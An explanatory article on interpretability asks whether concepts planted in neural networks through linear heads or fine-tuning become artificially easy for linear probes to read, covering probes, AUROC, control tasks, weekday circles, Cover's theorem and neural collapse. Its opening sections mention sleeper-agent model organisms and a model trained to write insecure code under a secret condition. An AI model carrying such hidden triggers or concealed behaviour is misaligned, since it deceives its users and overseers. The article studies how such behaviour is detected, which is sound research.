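# Does training through a linear readout make a planted concept artificially linear?

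## Planted concepts, probes and linear readouts

In interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks, a planted concept is a concept, rule or behaviour that experimenters deliberately train into a model so that they know what a working method should find. A researcher who claims to have found "deception" among a chatbot's internal numbers has little to check the claim against, unless the chatbot was deliberately trained to deceive under a stated condition. Planted concepts are therefore commonly used to test methods for reading a model's internal state, including the linear probe, a simple classifier that takes weighted sums of that state.

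One objection to testing probes on planted concepts is that the training that plants a concept also shapes how the network represents it. Many planting procedures read the concept out of the network through weighted sums and train the network until those sums give the right values. A linear probe also takes weighted sums, so its success is unsurprising. Concepts that a model learns without planting may take forms less suited to a linear probe. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The question matters for AI safety because Anthropic's linear probes detected planted "sleeper agent" misbehaviour almost perfectly, and Anthropic warned that the planting procedure might explain why detection was so easy.

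### Hidden states and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state, or activation, is the vector for one token position at one layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stack of layers as updating a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the total through a linear projection, computes something, and adds its result back in. The hidden state at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. For example, if a token starts as (1, 0, 0.5), the first layer adds (0.5, −1, 0) and the second adds (0.5, 0, 0), then the hidden state after two layers is (2,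 −1, 0.5). Real models use hundreds of numbers per vector, or tens of thousands in the largest.

The model reads from and writes to the vector linearly, but much of the computation in between is nonlinear. A concept such as "this remark is sarcastic" therefore need not end up in the vector in a simple form.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final hidden state and applies the unembedding, a matrix with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the sum of the numbers in the rescaled hidden state, weighted by that token's row. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A classification head works the same way but has one row per category, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Both are linear readouts, meaning steps that take weighted sums of the hidden state. The readout layer is the layer whose hidden state passes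 through a linear readout to compute the training loss. Researchers can also apply the unembedding to a hidden state from a middle layer to see which tokens already score highly, a technique called the logit lens.

### Linear probes and AUROC

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe as a measuring instrument and compared it to a thermometer. The researcher freezes the network, collects hidden states for inputs whose category is known, and fits a classifier of the form softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the hidden state and *W* and *b* are the probe's weights and offsets. For a yes-or-no concept, a single row of weights is enough.

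Suppose a probe for "this text is about baking" has weights (0.5, −1, 2) and offset −1. For the hidden state from earlier, (2, −1, 0.5), the score is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.88. A different text with the hidden state (−1, 1, 0.5) scores −1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.18. If the probe accurately classifies inputs that weren't used to fit it, the concept is linearly decodable at that layer.

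A classification head and a linear probe have the same formula, but a head's training errors are passed back through the network and change its hidden states, while a probe's errors change only the probe. The objection rests on the fact that the same formula can be used both to plant the concept and to find it later.

Researchers often report a probe's performance as its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked input with the concept scores higher than a randomly picked input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every input with the concept scores higher than every input without it. If three baking texts score 2, 1.2 and 0.3, and two other texts score 0.5 and −1.5, the baking text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on the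 order of the scores, a probe that separates the two groups by a tiny margin gets the same 1 as a probe that separates them by a large one. An AUROC therefore gives little idea of a concept's salience, which is how much of the variation in hidden states the concept accounts for.

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to the concept or the training. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small, untrained network for classifying handwritten digits. Passing the images through its layers of random weights was enough to reduce the probes' test error from 8% to 2%. To show that planting made a concept linear, researchers therefore need a comparison with the model before planting.

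A probe on word-level hidden states can also do well by memorising one label for each word. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They fitted a second probe to a control task, in which each word type has a random label, and subtracted its score from the real probe's score. They used the difference, called selectivity, to measure linear decodability.

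### Ways of planting a concept

The most direct method is to train the network to predict the concept's label through a linear head. The head can be at the end of an ordinary classifier or inside a language model. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a concept module between its last layer and its unembedding. The module estimates from the hidden state how strongly each labelled concept is present. It then rebuilds the hidden state largely as a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each labelled concept, with further terms for unlabelled concepts. By design, every token score therefore depends linearly on the concept strengths.

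A contrastive loss compares hidden states with one another instead of using category scores. It pulls hidden states together when their inputs share the concept and pushes them apart when they do not. Methods for recognising individual animals in photographs use a closely related objective. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) points out that such models have no classification head and that their training constrains only the distances between individuals. It is not obvious whether a concept planted through distances is as easy to read with weighted sums as one planted through a classification head.

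Experimenters usually plant a concept in a language model by fine-tuning on labelled outputs, which means training a finished model further on text that displays the concept. The result is often a model organism, a language model deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour so that researchers can test detection and interpretability methods on it. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger compared this approach to mouse studies, where scientists recreate a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

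The planted behaviour can be harmless. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to believe eight false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian dishes whenever food came up, or to mention submarines in any military context. Experimenters may train on example conversations, on synthetic documents such as invented news articles that presuppose the behaviour, or on pairs of answers from which the model learns to prefer one. None of these methods adds a special head for "likes Italian food". The loss acts on the tokens of the text, through the model's existing unembedding.

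### The argument in five premises

The objection is easier to test in pieces. Put as strongly as its defenders could wish, it runs as follows.

1. Experimenters train planted concepts through a linear readout.
2. Such training makes the concepts linearly decodable at the readout layer.
3. This linear form carries over to the layers and token positions where researchers fit their probes.
4. Natural concepts, those that a model came to represent in ordinary training without anyone supplying labels for them, are under no such pressure.
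5. Scores on planted concepts therefore overstate how well linear methods find natural ones.

The first premise is clearly true of concepts planted through a head. It applies only loosely to contrastive losses, which compare vectors with one another. For fine-tuned models it is true in a weaker sense, because the readout scores tokens and the concept may never be a token. For example, a model can be trained to write insecure code under a secret condition without being trained to state the condition.

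Nobody seriously disputes the second premise for a linear head that classifies new inputs correctly, since a probe could copy the head's weights. Whether the premise holds for the other two methods is an open question, as is how much a concept's own label helps compared with text that only displays the concept.

The third premise is disputed even for heads. Alain and Bengio wrote that the usual classification loss directly pushes the last layer to become linearly separable, while earlier layers do so "only as a by-product". This indirect effect can be large. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand categories, their probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block, although no loss acted directly on the blocks in between. Most of the early layers were still hard to read with a linear probe.

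*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports more consistent results for fine-tuned language models. It tested "Taboo" models, which give hints about a hidden word without saying it. It fitted linear probes at four depths to distinguish five hidden words, and probes fitted under one combination of prompt and training set-up worked well under the others. A hidden word may be an easy case for linear probes, though, because the unembedding normally has weights for that word.

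The fourth premise is the most criticized. Ordinary language models also learn through a linear readout, the unembedding, from the first step of training. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argued in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces any feature that a transformer decodes through a linear interface to occupy the same linear subspace in every context. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already given a reason for models to store features linearly that does not depend on the output, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A later layer can pick up a linearly stored feature in one step but would need more steps for a feature stored in another form.

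Two other lines of work point to the same conclusion. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives, from assumptions about how text arises, that next-token training yields hidden states that are roughly linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of concepts. Wang and colleagues followed two open Pythia models through pretraining, using twelve linguistic concepts such as parts of speech, and examined in which directions a small change to the hidden state would most affect the next-token loss. Through most of training, the loss was more sensitive to changes along the concepts' directions than control tasks with random labels would explain.

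To show that planting makes concepts *artificially* linear, one must identify a pressure beyond the one every language model is under from its linear unembedding. Defenders of the premise reply that the unembedding scores next tokens, and a natural concept such as a speaker's insincerity may influence those tokens only faintly and after several more steps of computation, whereas a planting loss can target the concept directly. How much this difference matters is an empirical question.

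The fifth premise needs separate evidence about the form natural concepts take, because a concept under no pressure to be linear might be linear anyway. Planted concepts may also be too easy to find for a reason other than their form. The blog post *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025), by Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum, describes how Slocum planted false facts in models for auditors to practice on. The facts were so salient that they "made the problem too easy": a logit lens analysis revealed them before anyone had asked a relevant question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues later found such traces across 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's on unrelated web text, and the difference alone revealed much about the training data.

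These two reports support the conclusion that some benchmarks overstate how well the methods they test work, but not that artificial linearity is the cause. A linear concept can be faint or strong, and fine-tuning that strengthened it would raise detection scores without making it more linear. Szablewski and colleagues matched their models for how often each showed its quirk and still found large differences in how easily interpretability methods uncovered it, depending on the training method, the data and the base model. A single answer may therefore not hold for all planted concepts.

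## What it means for a concept to be represented linearly

Researchers use "linear" for several claims about hidden states. The best known is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models store concepts as directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is a family of claims, and that studies that seem to test the same hypothesis may be testing different ones. The objection that training through a linear readout makes a planted concept artificially linear is ambiguous in the same way. For example, a concept can be linear in the sense of lying in a flat plane of the hidden state, yet a linear probe may still fail to read it.

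### Four ways to store a concept

In the simplest case, a concept is a one-dimensional feature, meaning that the model represents it along a single direction. Suppose a model stores a text's formality along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The model then adds (1.2, 1.6) to the hidden state of a text with formality 2, and (−0.6, −0.8) to that of a text with formality −1. A probe with weights (0.6, 0.8) returns the formality exactly, as long as nothing else in the hidden state varies along that direction.

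Other concepts need several directions together, such as the position of a weekday on a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found weekday circles in real models and defined when a concept truly needs more than one dimension. No rotation of the axes can split such a concept into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active at the same time. A place's latitude and longitude fill two directions but can split into two independent numbers. A dog's breed can split into one direction per breed, since a dog normally has only one breed. A circle splits in neither way, because knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values.

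Engels and colleagues call such a circle linear in one sense, because it lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and nonlinear in another, because that subspace has more than one dimension. The disagreement is about more than wording. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs features that each have a single direction, so a circle alone doesn't refute the one-direction view. The same paper found features that fail a stricter test of linearity, which requires that scaling a vector scales the strength of its concept. If a coordinate holds the cosine of an angle, doubling it gives either the cosine of a different angle or a number outside cosine's range.

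A concept can also be a nonlinear function of parts that are each easy to read. Suppose one direction records whether a model's answer to a question is "yes" and another records whether the true answer is "yes". The model is wrong when exactly one of the two holds, a pattern called XOR (exclusive or). If we plot the four combinations as the corners of a square, the model is wrong at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and right at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the wrong corners from the right ones. A linear probe scores each corner with a weighted sum plus an offset, so its scores at the two wrong corners add up to the same total as its scores at the two right corners. To classify all four correctly, it would need a positive total for the wrong corners and a negative total for the right ones.

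A line can get three of the four corners right, for example by calling the model wrong whenever at least one of the two is "yes". The resulting 75% accuracy makes the probe look better than it is. If the four combinations are equally common, every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because rotating the square by 180 degrees reverses the order of the scores but leaves the labels unchanged.

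XOR becomes linear if the hidden state also has a direction for "both are yes", because XOR equals the sum of the two parts minus twice their product, and that product is 1 only when both are yes. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights almost always makes such features linearly readable, if few features are active at once. A linear probe may therefore read an XOR that the network never learned to compute.

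A linear probe can also fail when a concept is stored by magnitude or curvature. Suppose that texts with the concept have hidden states spread evenly around a circle of radius 2, and texts without it around a circle of radius 1 with the same centre. Every linear score again has an AUROC of 0.5, for the same reason as with XOR, but a probe that adds the squares of the two coordinates separates the groups perfectly.

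Elhage and colleagues gave a more compact scheme, which packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. It rounds the first number *x* down to one of *Z* levels and uses the second number *y* to fill the space between levels:

*t* = (⌊*Zx*⌋ + *y*) / *Z*

With *Z* = 10, *x* = 0.37 and *y* = 0.62, the result is 0.362. The first decimal place holds the first decimal digit of *x*, and the later places hold *y*. If *x* and *y* are independent and uniformly distributed, a linear probe on *t* explains about 98% of the variance of *x* but only 1% of the variance of *y*, even though *y* can be recovered in full. Elhage and colleagues doubted that models use such schemes widely. A model would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them, and the sharp steps are probably hard to learn. However, small recurrent networks have learned to store sequences by magnitude.

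### Linear representation and linear accessibility

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as equivalent. Linear representation concerns how the hidden state is put together. The hidden state *h* is a sum of vectors, one for each concept:

*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

Each *z* is the strength of a concept in the text, and each *a* is that concept's fixed representation vector. Linear accessibility means that each concept's strength can be read back from *h* using a probe vector *b* whose dot product with *h* is within a small tolerance of *z*.

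Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). A text with cat strength 2 and happy strength 3 has the hidden state (5, 3). A probe that uses the cat vector returns 5, because the happy vector adds 3 to the score. The probe (1, −1) returns the correct 2, because it is perpendicular to the happy vector.

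A good probe vector therefore needs to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors of the other concepts, but it need not point in the same direction as its own concept's vector. Garg and colleagues proved that these two can even be nearly perpendicular, so the weights of a successful probe don't reliably show what a model adds to its hidden state when a concept is present. Yao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of vector also change differently when the units change. If we multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by ten, the first coordinate of each representation vector grows tenfold, while a probe's first weight must shrink tenfold to give the same score.

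A concept can also be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Suppose three concepts have unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each text contains only one of the concepts. A nonlinear decoder can identify the concept from the hidden state's direction and its strength from the hidden state's length. A linear probe cannot do this accurately. The three vectors sum to zero, so if a probe outputs 1 for its own concept's vector, its outputs for the other two must sum to −1. They average −0.5, when the correct output is 0 because the probe's concept is absent.

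This interference gets worse as more concepts occur together. If a model stores *m* concepts and at most *k* of them are present in any text, about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough for nonlinear decoding. Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoding needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, and that on the order of *k*² log *m* are enough. Ignoring the logarithms, ten times as many concepts per text would require about ten times as many dimensions for a nonlinear decoder and about a hundred times as many for a linear one.

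Essentially the same lower bound holds when a probe only has to produce a binary output. Linear accessibility is therefore a stronger claim than linear representation. Even so, the number of concepts that a linear decoder can read grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A yes-or-no concept is weakly accessible if some threshold on a probe's score separates every input with the concept from every input without it, however narrowly. It is strongly accessible, the sense Hänni and colleagues prefer, if the score is close to 1 for every input with the concept and close to 0 for every other input. They showed that a network's next layer can combine two strongly accessible concepts into "both" or "either", and that the results are again easy to read. If two concepts are only weakly accessible, their margins may be so small that no single further layer makes "both" or "either" separable.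 A perfect AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model can easily use the concept.

### Seven weekdays on a circle

Whether a concept is represented linearly can depend on what we try to read from the hidden state. For example, the days of the week could lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and each later day a seventh of a turn (about 51 degrees) further round. Each day's coordinates are then the cosine and sine of its angle.

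In this plane, a line can separate any single day from the others, so a linear probe can answer "Is it Tuesday?" If the probe's weights are Tuesday's coordinates, Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score less. A threshold of 0.8 then separates Tuesday from the rest.

There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to label the seven days yes or no. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so the days on one side must be consecutive. A run of one to six consecutive days can start on any of the seven days, which gives 42 labellings, and "every day" and "no day" bring the total to 44. These include "Is it the weekend?", since Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but not "Is it Monday, Wednesday or Friday?"

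A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 confirms the count. In the form given in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013), *m* points in *n* dimensions have at most

2 × [C(*m*−1, 0) + C(*m*−1, 1) + … + C(*m*−1, *n*)]

linearly separable labellings, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For seven points in a plane, this is 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains where the formula comes from. For example, six points in a plane have 32 separable labellings. If a line that produces one of these labellings can also pass through a new seventh point, tilting the line slightly one way or the other puts that point on either side, so the seventh point can take either label. Otherwise, it can take only one. Lines through the new point can produce 12 of the 32 labellings, so seven points have 32 + 12 = 44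 separable labellings.

The best linear prediction of the day's number (1 for Monday through 7 for Sunday) from the same circle is 4 − cos *θ* − 2.08 sin *θ*, where *θ* is the day's angle.

| Day | Number | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 3.00 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1.75 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 2.20 |
| Thursday | 4 | 4.00 |
| Friday | 5 | 5.80 |
| Saturday | 6 | 6.25 |
| Sunday | 7 | 5.00 |

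The squared errors add up to 9.4, compared with 28 for always guessing the average of 4, so the prediction explains about 66% of the variance. Most of the error comes from Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours on the circle but six apart in the numbering. A reader that measures the angle would recover every number exactly.

The same seven points thus represent some features linearly but not others. Elhage and colleagues made the general point that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". The cosine and sine of the weekday's angle can each be read along a single direction, but the day's number cannot, although it carries the same information.

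The calculation also assumes that the probe is given only the plane of the circle. A real hidden state has many more dimensions, and the weekdays may differ along some of them, perhaps because they are different words. If the seven points spread out into six dimensions without any special alignment, Cover's formula gives 2 × 64 = 128 separable labellings, which is all of them. A linear probe could then also fit the day's number exactly. So a picture of a weekday circle in two dimensions doesn't show that a linear probe on the whole hidden state would fail.

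### When a probe's success is cheap

The same arithmetic can make a probe's success meaningless. Suppose a researcher collects 49 prompts by combining seven weekdays with seven questions of the form "What day comes three days later?", and the model's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. There are about 563 trillion ways to label the prompts yes or no. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates Cover's result that every labelling of a set of points is linearly separable if the points are in general position and don't outnumber the dimensions. General position here means that no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. If the 49 hidden states meet that condition, a linear probe could separate the prompts without error whether they were labelled by weekday or by coin flip.

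Numerical labels are no harder to fit than yes-or-no labels. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) note in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* that a linear map can send linearly independent points to any values, provided there are no more points than dimensions. A perfect fit to the day numbers of 49 prompts would be as uninformative as a perfect fit to yes-or-no ones.

Real hidden states are often not in general position. Two prompts may produce nearly the same vector, or the vectors for many prompts may lie close to a low-dimensional surface. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that the number of separable labellings is then lower than Cover's count. Such structure can make a perfect fit less trivial, but a researcher would need to check that it is present.

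The usual safeguard is to test the probe on new inputs. A probe that has fitted coin-flip labels will do no better than chance on new prompts labelled by fresh coin flips. But this test fails when a word such as "Tuesday" appears in both the training and test sets and the probe has memorised its label.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control tasks that Wang and colleagues later used to correct for such memorising. The corrections can be large. Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe to identify 45 parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. The probe reached 97.2% accuracy, but it also reached 71.2% on the control task's random labels, so its selectivity (the difference between the two) was only 26.0 points. Controls can also reverse a comparison between layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe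 was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4 points). Its higher accuracy on the first layer may have come from easier access to the identity of each word.

A control is useful only if it tests for the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning would succeed. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. One control therefore gave all hidden states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The probes' AUROC exceeded that of the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, which is good evidence that the probes picked up more than position.

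Low selectivity on a control task is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the concept is missing from the hidden state. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompted the language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that a high score on random labels must come from the probe alone, because the hidden states may also help with the control task.

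### The gap between linear and nonlinear probes

A linear probe may score low because the hidden state doesn't encode the concept, or because it encodes the concept in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Researchers can distinguish these cases by also fitting a small nonlinear probe, usually a network with one hidden layer, to the same hidden states and labels. The nonlinear probe's score on held-out inputs minus the linear probe's is a working measure of how nonlinearly the hidden state encodes the concept.

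On the weekday circle, the gap is zero for "Is it Tuesday?" and about 34 percentage points of variance for the day's number, if the nonlinear probe recovers the angle perfectly. For XOR with equally common combinations, the gap is 0.5 in AUROC. The gap for a concept depends on the layer and can disappear at a later one, for example once the network has computed the "both" feature that makes XOR linear.

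A nonlinear probe can also memorise more than a linear one, so a gap between their accuracies can appear even when the concept is no more nonlinear than before. In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech test, a nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% accuracy, almost the same as the linear probe. On random labels it reached 92.8%, compared with 71.2% for the linear probe.

In their second test, the probes predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The nonlinear probe scored 92.3%, and a bilinear probe, which is linear in each of the two word vectors it compares, scored 89.0%. But the nonlinear probe was also better at fitting random labels, scoring 93.0% against 82.4%, so its 3.3-point lead on the real task is weak evidence that the grammar was stored nonlinearly.

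Keeping the nonlinear probe small helps prevent it from memorizing labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on parts of speech barely changed, but its accuracy on random labels fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Both probes' control scores still need to be reported with the gap. But a probe that is too small may miss a complicated code, such as two numbers packed into one. So unless the linear probe itself does well, a gap near zero doesn't show that a concept is linear.

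Comparing the gap between linear and nonlinear probes before and after planting, at the same layer and on the same inputs, can help show whether planting makes a concept artificially linear. If it does, the linear probe should improve to match a nonlinear probe that could already read the concept. If planting only makes the concept more salient, both probes may improve while much of the gap remains.

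## What training through a linear head guarantees

When experimenters plant a concept through a classification head, the trained head can serve as a linear probe, and its loss sets an upper limit on its error rate. But this guarantee is weak for rare concepts, doesn't determine the concept's geometric form, and holds only at the layer and token positions to which the head applies.

### From a low loss to a linear classifier

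Classification heads usually learn by minimising cross-entropy. The loss on one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the head gives to the correct category. The loss is about 0.105 when *p* is 0.9, and ln 2 (about 0.693) when *p* is 0.5.

The head misclassifies an example when some wrong category gets at least as much probability as the correct one. The correct category then has a probability of at most one half, so the example costs at least 0.693. No example costs less than zero, so

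share of misclassified examples ≤ average loss / ln 2

An average loss of 0.05 therefore means the head misclassifies at most 7.2% of those examples, and a loss of 0.01 means at most 1.4%. The bound holds for any number of categories.

The words "those examples" matter, because only a low loss on held-out inputs shows that the concept is linearly decodable.

The loss also sets a lower bound on the AUROC. Suppose the head misses a share *g* of the inputs with a yes-or-no concept and wrongly flags a share *f* of the inputs without it. Whenever it correctly classifies both an input with the concept and an input without it, it also scores the first higher than the second, so the AUROC is at least (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*). If half of the inputs have the concept, a loss of 0.05 guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.85.

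For rare concepts, the same loss may be almost uninformative. If 1% of inputs have the concept, a head that assigns it a 1% probability on every input has an average loss of 0.056. A loss of 0.05 is barely better, so researchers should compare a head's loss with that of this constant guess.

For a reasonably common concept, then, a low held-out loss establishes the objection's second premise, that the concept is linearly decodable at the readout layer. It doesn't show that the head caused this, because the concept may have been linearly decodable before planting.

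### Circles and neural collapse

A linear head does not force a concept onto a single direction. Suppose again that the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, and that a linear head has one category per day, with each day's weights equal to ten times its coordinates. On a Tuesday, the head gives a score of 10 to Tuesday, 6.2 each to Monday and Wednesday, and negative scores to the other days. The average loss is about 0.045.

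A network could therefore reach a low loss on weekday labels through a linear head and still keep the weekdays on a circle. In the plane of that circle, a linear probe for the day's number would do as badly as before. Training through a linear head guarantees only that a linear probe can recover the distinctions in the labels, such as whether the day is Tuesday.

More training, however, may replace the circle with another arrangement. In six dimensions, seven vectors of length 1 can be placed so that the cosine between any two is −1/6. If the head's weights are again ten times each day's coordinates, the correct day scores 10 and every other day scores −1.7. The average loss is about 0.00005, almost 900 times lower than on the circle, where the vectors also have length 1.

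Classifiers often approach such an arrangement when training continues after their error has stopped falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this in 2020 for networks trained with cross-entropy and named it neural collapse. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (Wang and Palmer, 2023) summarises its main features. The last layer's hidden states converge to the average for their category. If the categories are equally common, the averages settle at equal angles to one another. The head's weights line up with these averages, so classifying an input amounts to finding the nearest average.

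Full collapse would erase the order of the week, since Monday would be as far from Friday as from Tuesday. A linear probe could even fit the day's number, because the seven points would span six dimensions. The concept would also become extremely salient, because hidden states would differ in little except their category. Neural collapse is therefore the best theoretical reason to expect planted concepts to look artificially simple.

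It is less clear how often collapse happens outside the training set. Wang and Palmer cite Hui and colleagues (2022), who found that collapse may not occur on test examples and that more of it may make a network worse at new tasks. Wang and Palmer also trained image classifiers with a contrastive loss. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories, compressed most of the information about the category into ten dimensions. A network trained on a different set of images needed about 70 dimensions for the same ten categories, which Wang and Palmer describe as a noisier version of the collapse.

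Full collapse is also unlikely in a language model's ordinary training. Most texts have several plausible continuations, so the next-token loss can't approach zero. Collapse seems more likely when experimenters train a model repeatedly on a small set of labelled examples.

### Many heads on the same variables

Training several linear heads on a shared hidden state can make more than their own labels linearly decodable. If the labels are answers to different yes-or-no questions about the same underlying variables, the network may have to represent those variables linearly. Johnston and Fusi found this in 2023 in simple feedforward networks. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, proved a version of this result for networks that accumulate noisy evidence over time.

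In their experiments, each trial has a hidden point with *D* coordinates, drawn at random between −0.5 and 0.5. At every time step, the network receives a noisy copy of the point after a fixed random network has scrambled it. Each task has a random line (or plane, in higher dimensions) through the space, and the network must report which side the point is on. The network answers all the tasks at once, each through a linear readout and a sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability.

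An example with two coordinates and two tasks shows why this makes the coordinates linear. One task is to decide whether *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive, and the other whether *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive. Because the evidence is noisy, the best answer to each is a probability, which is close to 0.5 when the sum or difference is near zero and closer to 0 or 1 when it is further away. To produce the right probabilities, the scores must be nearly proportional to the sum and the difference.

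Suppose the scores are ten times those quantities. For the point (0.3, 0.1), they are 4 and 2, which the sigmoid turns into probabilities of 0.98 and 0.88. Dividing the sum of the scores by 20 gives *x*₁ = 0.3, and dividing their difference by 20 gives *x*₂ = 0.1. Since the scores are weighted sums of the hidden state, the coordinates are too, and a linear probe can read both.

The theorem requires at least as many tasks as coordinates, with lines that together cover every dimension. It also requires noise. Without noise, the right answer is a probability of 0 or 1 however far the point is from the line, so the scores need not reflect that distance. The theorem also assumes that the network gives the best possible probabilities. If the network's errors are independent and average to zero, the error in the recovered coordinates shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the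 number of tasks.

The trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. Vafidis and colleagues first tested recurrent networks, which update one hidden state at each time step, on points with two coordinates. They fitted a linear decoder to hidden states from three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter. It explained 96% of the variance there (the median of five networks), compared with 97% for a decoder fitted on the whole space. This is a harder test than ordinary held-out inputs, because the fitting data included no points from that region.

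With more coordinates, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than coordinates. When there were at least as many tasks as coordinates, transformers with the GPT-2 architecture represented the coordinates almost perfectly, while recurrent networks often needed more tasks. Extra noise during training partly made up for a lack of tasks. For example, a recurrent network trained on three tasks with more noise could match one trained on twelve.

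Training on a benchmark with dozens of related labels could therefore make variables that are not themselves labels linearly decodable. For example, heads for "hotter than 10 degrees" and "hotter than 20 degrees" could make the temperature itself easy to read. If all the concepts in such a benchmark depend on a few variables, the number of labels needs to grow only with the number of variables.

However, the theorem recovers the coordinates in which the boundaries between "yes" and "no" are straight. If every label marks a run of consecutive weekdays, the same reasoning gives the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the weekly circle. Training on many such labels would then preserve the circle instead of replacing it with a line.

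Linear heads also don't give each variable its own axis. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) explains that if we apply an invertible linear map to every hidden state, the best-fitting head can undo it and make exactly the same predictions. The lowest achievable loss is therefore the same whether the hidden state stores *x*₁ and *x*₂ separately or stores their sum and difference. To separate the variables, Lachapelle and colleagues required each head to use as few features as possible, and their proof assumes infinitely many tasks.

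Vafidis and colleagues nevertheless found that the directions for different coordinates were close to perpendicular when there were many tasks, and in transformers even when there were only as many tasks as coordinates. Their theorem predicts this for a state that consists of the task scores. A hidden state with a freely trained readout could be skewed and still produce the same scores, so the heads alone don't guarantee the near-perpendicular directions found in the trained networks. A linear probe works whether or not the directions are perpendicular, but a method that examines one neuron at a time may not, because individual units in both kinds of network responded to a mixture of the two coordinates.

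### Replacing the linear head with a nonlinear one

Training the same kind of network without a linear head can show whether the head is responsible for a concept's linear form. The closest published test is a small experiment by Saurez and colleagues on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to compute such divisions, using a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small nonlinear network, as the head instead of the usual linear unembedding. They also fitted a linear probe to the hidden states that the head received. The nonlinear head reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while the linear probe reached about 20%. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so the answer was partly linearly decodable, but far less so than the head's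 accuracy would suggest.

The runs differed only in their random starting point. In some of them, the transformer arranged its number embeddings in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. As with the weekdays, weighted sums can pick out each point on the circle.

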